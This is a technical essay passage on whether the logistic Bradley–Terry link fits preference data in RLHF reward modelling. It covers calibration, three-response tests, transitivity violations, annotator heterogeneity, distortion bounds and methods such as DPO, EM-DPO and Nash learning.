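A reward model is calibrated if, for example, the responses it gives an 80% chance of winning win 80% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) plots the accuracy of its reward models against the difference Δ between two responses' scores, next to the logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)). Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly less well calibrated than models trained on helpfulness data alone. *WildReward* (2026) reports an expected calibration error below 3%. This error is the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

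Using such results to support the logistic link is circular, because training fits the scores so that the logistic function of their differences matches the labels. If annotators follow another curve, training compensates by stretching some differences and compressing others. When each prompt has only one comparison, a flexible enough model can compensate perfectly for any link by setting the score difference to that comparison's log-odds.

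Even when compensation is imperfect, the calibration error can be too small to notice. DPO's fit to the three-response example got the spacing of rewards badly wrong, yet its calibration error would be 2.4 percentage points, also below 3%. If the two most lopsided comparisons fell in the same bin, their errors would cancel and the calibration error would drop to 0.8 percentage points.

The *WildReward* figure is even weaker evidence. It comes from fitting two extra sigmoid parameters to half of a benchmark's data and testing on the other half, and the labels are the benchmark's own, not a sample of human votes.

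Poor calibration isn't evidence against the logistic link, because an overconfident model can be miscalibrated even if the link is correct. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that calibration error fell as the noise in the UltraFeedback labels rose, a result that seems unlikely to reflect how annotators choose.

### A test that needs no reward scale

A direct test uses three responses to one prompt. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that for any strictly increasing link Φ, two of the preference probabilities determine the third:

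P(C beats A) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(B beats A)) + Φ⁻¹(P(C beats B))).

The rewards no longer appear, so one can check a proposed link against win rates alone. Suppose B beats A 73.1% of the time and C beats B equally often. The table shows how often C should then beat A under each of five links. The last column gives roughly how many independent labels each of the three comparisons would need for the expected departure from the logistic prediction to be twice its standard error.

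| Link | C beats A | Labels per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 88.1% | – |
| Probit (normal noise) | 89.1% | 8,000 |
| Logistic, but one label in ten is random | 86.6% | 4,000 |
| Half the annotators six times as sharp as the rest | 82.1% | 300 |
| Distorted link of the three-response example | 99.8% | 30 |

A badly distorted link would be easy to detect, but distinguishing logistic from probit noise would take a very large study. Pooling data across many prompts would reduce the number of labels needed for each prompt.

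Ordinary preference data rarely permit a test of the logistic link. In a typical training set, each response appears in one comparison and receives one label, so there are no win rates from repeated comparisons to put into the formula. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of anonymous chatbots. The Arena data they cite cover 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model.

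Under the logistic link, a small change in a lopsided preference probability can also cause a large change in another prediction. Xu and Kankanhalli give an example in which the first response beats the third 99% of the time and the third beats the second 2% of the time. Two trained models differ slightly on the first figure, with one estimating 99.99% and the other 98.01%. By their formula for the logistic link, the first model predicts that the first response beats the second 99.5% of the time (the paper prints 0.96), and the other model predicts 50%. They prove that every smooth link of the usual symmetric form has this sensitivity near 0 and 1, so replacing the logistic curve with another such link wouldn't remove it. A few careless labels can greatly change the implied reward of a clearly better response.

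### What repeated labels and formal tests have found

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat their judgments of the same responses after three days. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had first called a response "much" better, and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly" better. (The full data set has 821 judgments from 87 people.)

This rough estimate ignores ties and assumes that every comparison in a group has the same win probability p and that the two judgments are independent. The judgments then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so the observed agreement rates imply a p of about 0.85 for "much" and 0.71 for "slightly". The reward difference for "much" is then 1.9 times that for "slightly" under the logistic link, and 1.2 times under the distorted link. The data can't show which link is right, because nobody knows how much more "much" means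 than "slightly". Also, asking one person the same question again measures only that person's inconsistency, whereas the link used in training includes variation between people.

Preferences can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that AI judges of long answers violate transitivity at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. However, a perfectly logistic chooser also produces cycles by chance. If three responses are spaced one unit of reward apart and each choice is independent, 12.7% of triples form a cycle, so these rates alone don't contradict Bradley–Terry.

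The most thorough formal test examines language models' own choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave seven open-weight models every pair from sets of 50 items and asked which joke was funnier, which city was larger, which isotope had the longer half-life, or which person a runaway car should sacrifice. They asked each question in four wordings, with each pair presented in both orders.

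Chawla and colleagues tested a condition called strong stochastic transitivity, which every link in the table meets. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. They measured how far A's rate against C fell short of this requirement, averaged over triples of items, and compared the result with the shortfall that sampling noise would produce around a single ordering, without assuming any particular curve. They rejected the single ordering in nearly all combinations of model and task, and in all of them, with p below 0.01, after they held wording and order fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

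If these results held for training data, they would be a problem for both RSPO and DPO, which assume that one index explains the choices. It is unclear how far they do. Developers do use language models as annotators, but comparing jokes or isotopes is different from comparing answers to a user's request. A statistically significant violation can also be small. Chawla and colleagues fitted a second model that allows several orderings at once, and in eight of the 28 combinations nearly all the weight fell on a single ordering. For human answers to the runaway-car dilemmas, the estimate was equivalent to about 2.6 orderings.

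A poor fit may also come from a wrong assumption about what people judge, which an analyst could mistake for a fault in the logistic link. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), which did not use language-model data, compared two accounts of what people judge when they choose between stretches of behaviour. One account was based on the reward collected, and the other on regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. On 1,812 human preferences, the reward account had a prediction loss of 0.62 and the regret account 0.57, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

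No published study appears to isolate the shape of the link for human choices between language-model responses, although the statistical tools exist. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) estimates the link together with the players' strengths, assuming only that the link is increasing. A method like this could start to answer the question if it were applied to responses with many labels and complete triples.

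### Annotators who agree on rewards but differ in sharpness

Until someone measures the link directly, we can consider what would make it depart from logistic form. The mildest cause is that annotators share a reward but differ in how reliably they notice differences in it. Suppose again that half follow σ(3u) and half follow σ(u/2). The pooled log-odds for reward differences of 1, 2 and 3 are 1.31, 1.85 and 2.30, whereas a logistic link would give equal steps. The more reliable annotators are already nearly unanimous at a difference of 1, so most of the further increase in the win rate comes from the less reliable half.

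The pooled curve is steep near zero and flattens early, which is the opposite of the distorted link. It also harms DPO much less. With rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and balanced data, DPO fits steps in the ratio 1 to 1.4 instead of the true 1 to 2. With the reference policy that almost never produces C and a KL budget of 0.2, DPO loses about 1% of the achievable improvement, compared with 15% under the distorted link.

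Careless labelling bends the curve in a similar way. Chawla and colleagues model a share α of choices as random, which makes the preference probability α/2 + (1 − α)σ(u). With α at 0.1, the better response is chosen at most 95% of the time, so a logistic fit limits the estimate of how much better it is, even if the true difference is larger.

Ranking can handle both cases as long as the sharp and the careless annotators are spread evenly over the prompts. Imai and colleagues (2026) proposed another remedy, MixDPO. According to Khorasani and colleagues, it averages the preference probability over a learned distribution of annotators' sensitivities.

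### Annotators who want different things

Averaging does more damage when annotators disagree about the rewards. Suppose three equal groups rank A, B and C in the orders A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Each group gives rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to its first, second and third choices, and chooses by the logistic link. Averaged across the groups, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 52.7% of the time. No single set of rewards can reproduce this cycle in the true probabilities under any increasing link, so no index ranks all three comparisons correctly.

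Some constructed failures of Bradley–Terry come from cyclic preferences, even where the discussion is about the logistic link. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an example with four responses in two groups, where the average log-odds favour one group and the fitted Bradley–Terry rewards favour the other. Response b beats d 98% of the time, d beats c 94% and c beats b 64%. Because these preferences form a cycle, a better link would not fix the fit.

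Disagreement among users can also reverse a single comparison. Suppose 30% of users value response A at 1 and B at 0, while 70% value A at 0 and B at 0.2. The average value is 0.30 for A and 0.14 for B. If users choose with probability σ(5u), where u is the difference in value, B still wins 51.4% of the time, because each user gets only one vote, however strong their preference. DPO and RSPO would both favour B.

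Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how bad this can get. They define the distortion of a method as the highest average utility that any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method learns, in the worst case and with unlimited data. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each user follows a logistic link σ(ku) with the same sharpness k. If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

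(k/2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

For k = 5 this is about 2.5, so in the worst case the best method reaches only about 40% of the achievable utility. The bound also applies to ranking methods, because it comes from information the labels don't contain.

Some methods do worse than the bound requires. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this setting, have a distortion of at least roughly k without a KL limit. With a KL limit, their distortion can grow exponentially in k, and no function of k bounds it if the two responses in a comparison are not sampled independently. Nash learning from human feedback works from win rates instead of fitting a single reward. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the KL limit beats more than half the time, and its distortion is close to k/2 in every case. These results are worst cases over all possible populations, and Gölz and colleagues don't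 estimate how closely real users resemble the worst case.

Ordinary labels may not reveal that annotators disagree. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers a population in which half the annotators have one reward function and half have its exact opposite. Every comparison then splits 50–50, as it would if all the annotators were indifferent, and every index has an AUC of 0.5. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises a related ambiguity, since disagreement may reflect either lasting differences among people or indifference that a forced choice hides.

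Chidambaram and colleagues propose asking annotators to pick the best of three responses. Suppose half the annotators give the three responses rewards of 3, 0 and −3, and the other half give −3, 0 and 3. Under the usual extension of the logistic link, both halves pick the middle response about 5% of the time, whereas indifferent annotators would pick it a third of the time. When rewards are linear in known features, Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier econometric theorem to show that best-of-three choices identify the whole distribution of preferences, given enough annotators and enough variety in the responses.

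EM-DPO uses each annotator's labels to estimate which of several types that person belongs to, trains one policy per type with DPO, then repeats both steps. A second procedure combines the policies to limit the largest loss to any type. The approach keeps the logistic link but drops the single reward, while RSPO does the reverse.

### The case that the logistic link is good enough

The logistic curve has modest support as a description of human choice. Sun and colleagues trace it to chess ratings, where it replaced the normal curve because it fit better and was more convenient. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) likewise cites its tractability and its heavier tails, which older work found to suit real data. Sun and colleagues' derivation of the curve for preference labels requires annotators' biases to follow one particular distribution with the same spread for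 every prompt and response, which nothing about annotation guarantees.

They also argue that the exact form of the link hardly matters, because a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. Correct ranking is enough for a developer who generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. But training under a KL budget also depends on the spacing of rewards, which determines how the policy uses that budget.

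A stronger defence comes from Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Suppose a developer builds comparisons by drawing the winner from a "good" generator with distribution p₊ and the loser, independently, from a "bad" one with distribution p₋. The odds that y is the winner and y′ the loser, and not the reverse, are then

p₊(y) p₋(y′) / [p₊(y′) p₋(y)].

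The logarithm of this is r(y) − r(y′), with r(y) = log[p₊(y)/p₋(y)], so the logistic link holds exactly. An unknown-link method therefore has nothing to correct in synthetic preference data made this way. However, r(y) measures how typical a response is of the good generator, which may differ from how much people value it.

For human labels, the best argument for keeping the logistic link is that the departures with an obvious cause seem to do little harm. Switching between logistic and normal noise changes a prediction by about one percentage point, and a sixfold spread in sharpness lost about 1% of the achievable gain in the example above. The distorted link does more harm, and strong position bias could produce it. But a developer who records which response each annotator saw first can add a single position term to the logistic model. Given the display order, the choices in that example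 are exactly logistic, and DPO with the extra term would recover the right spacing.
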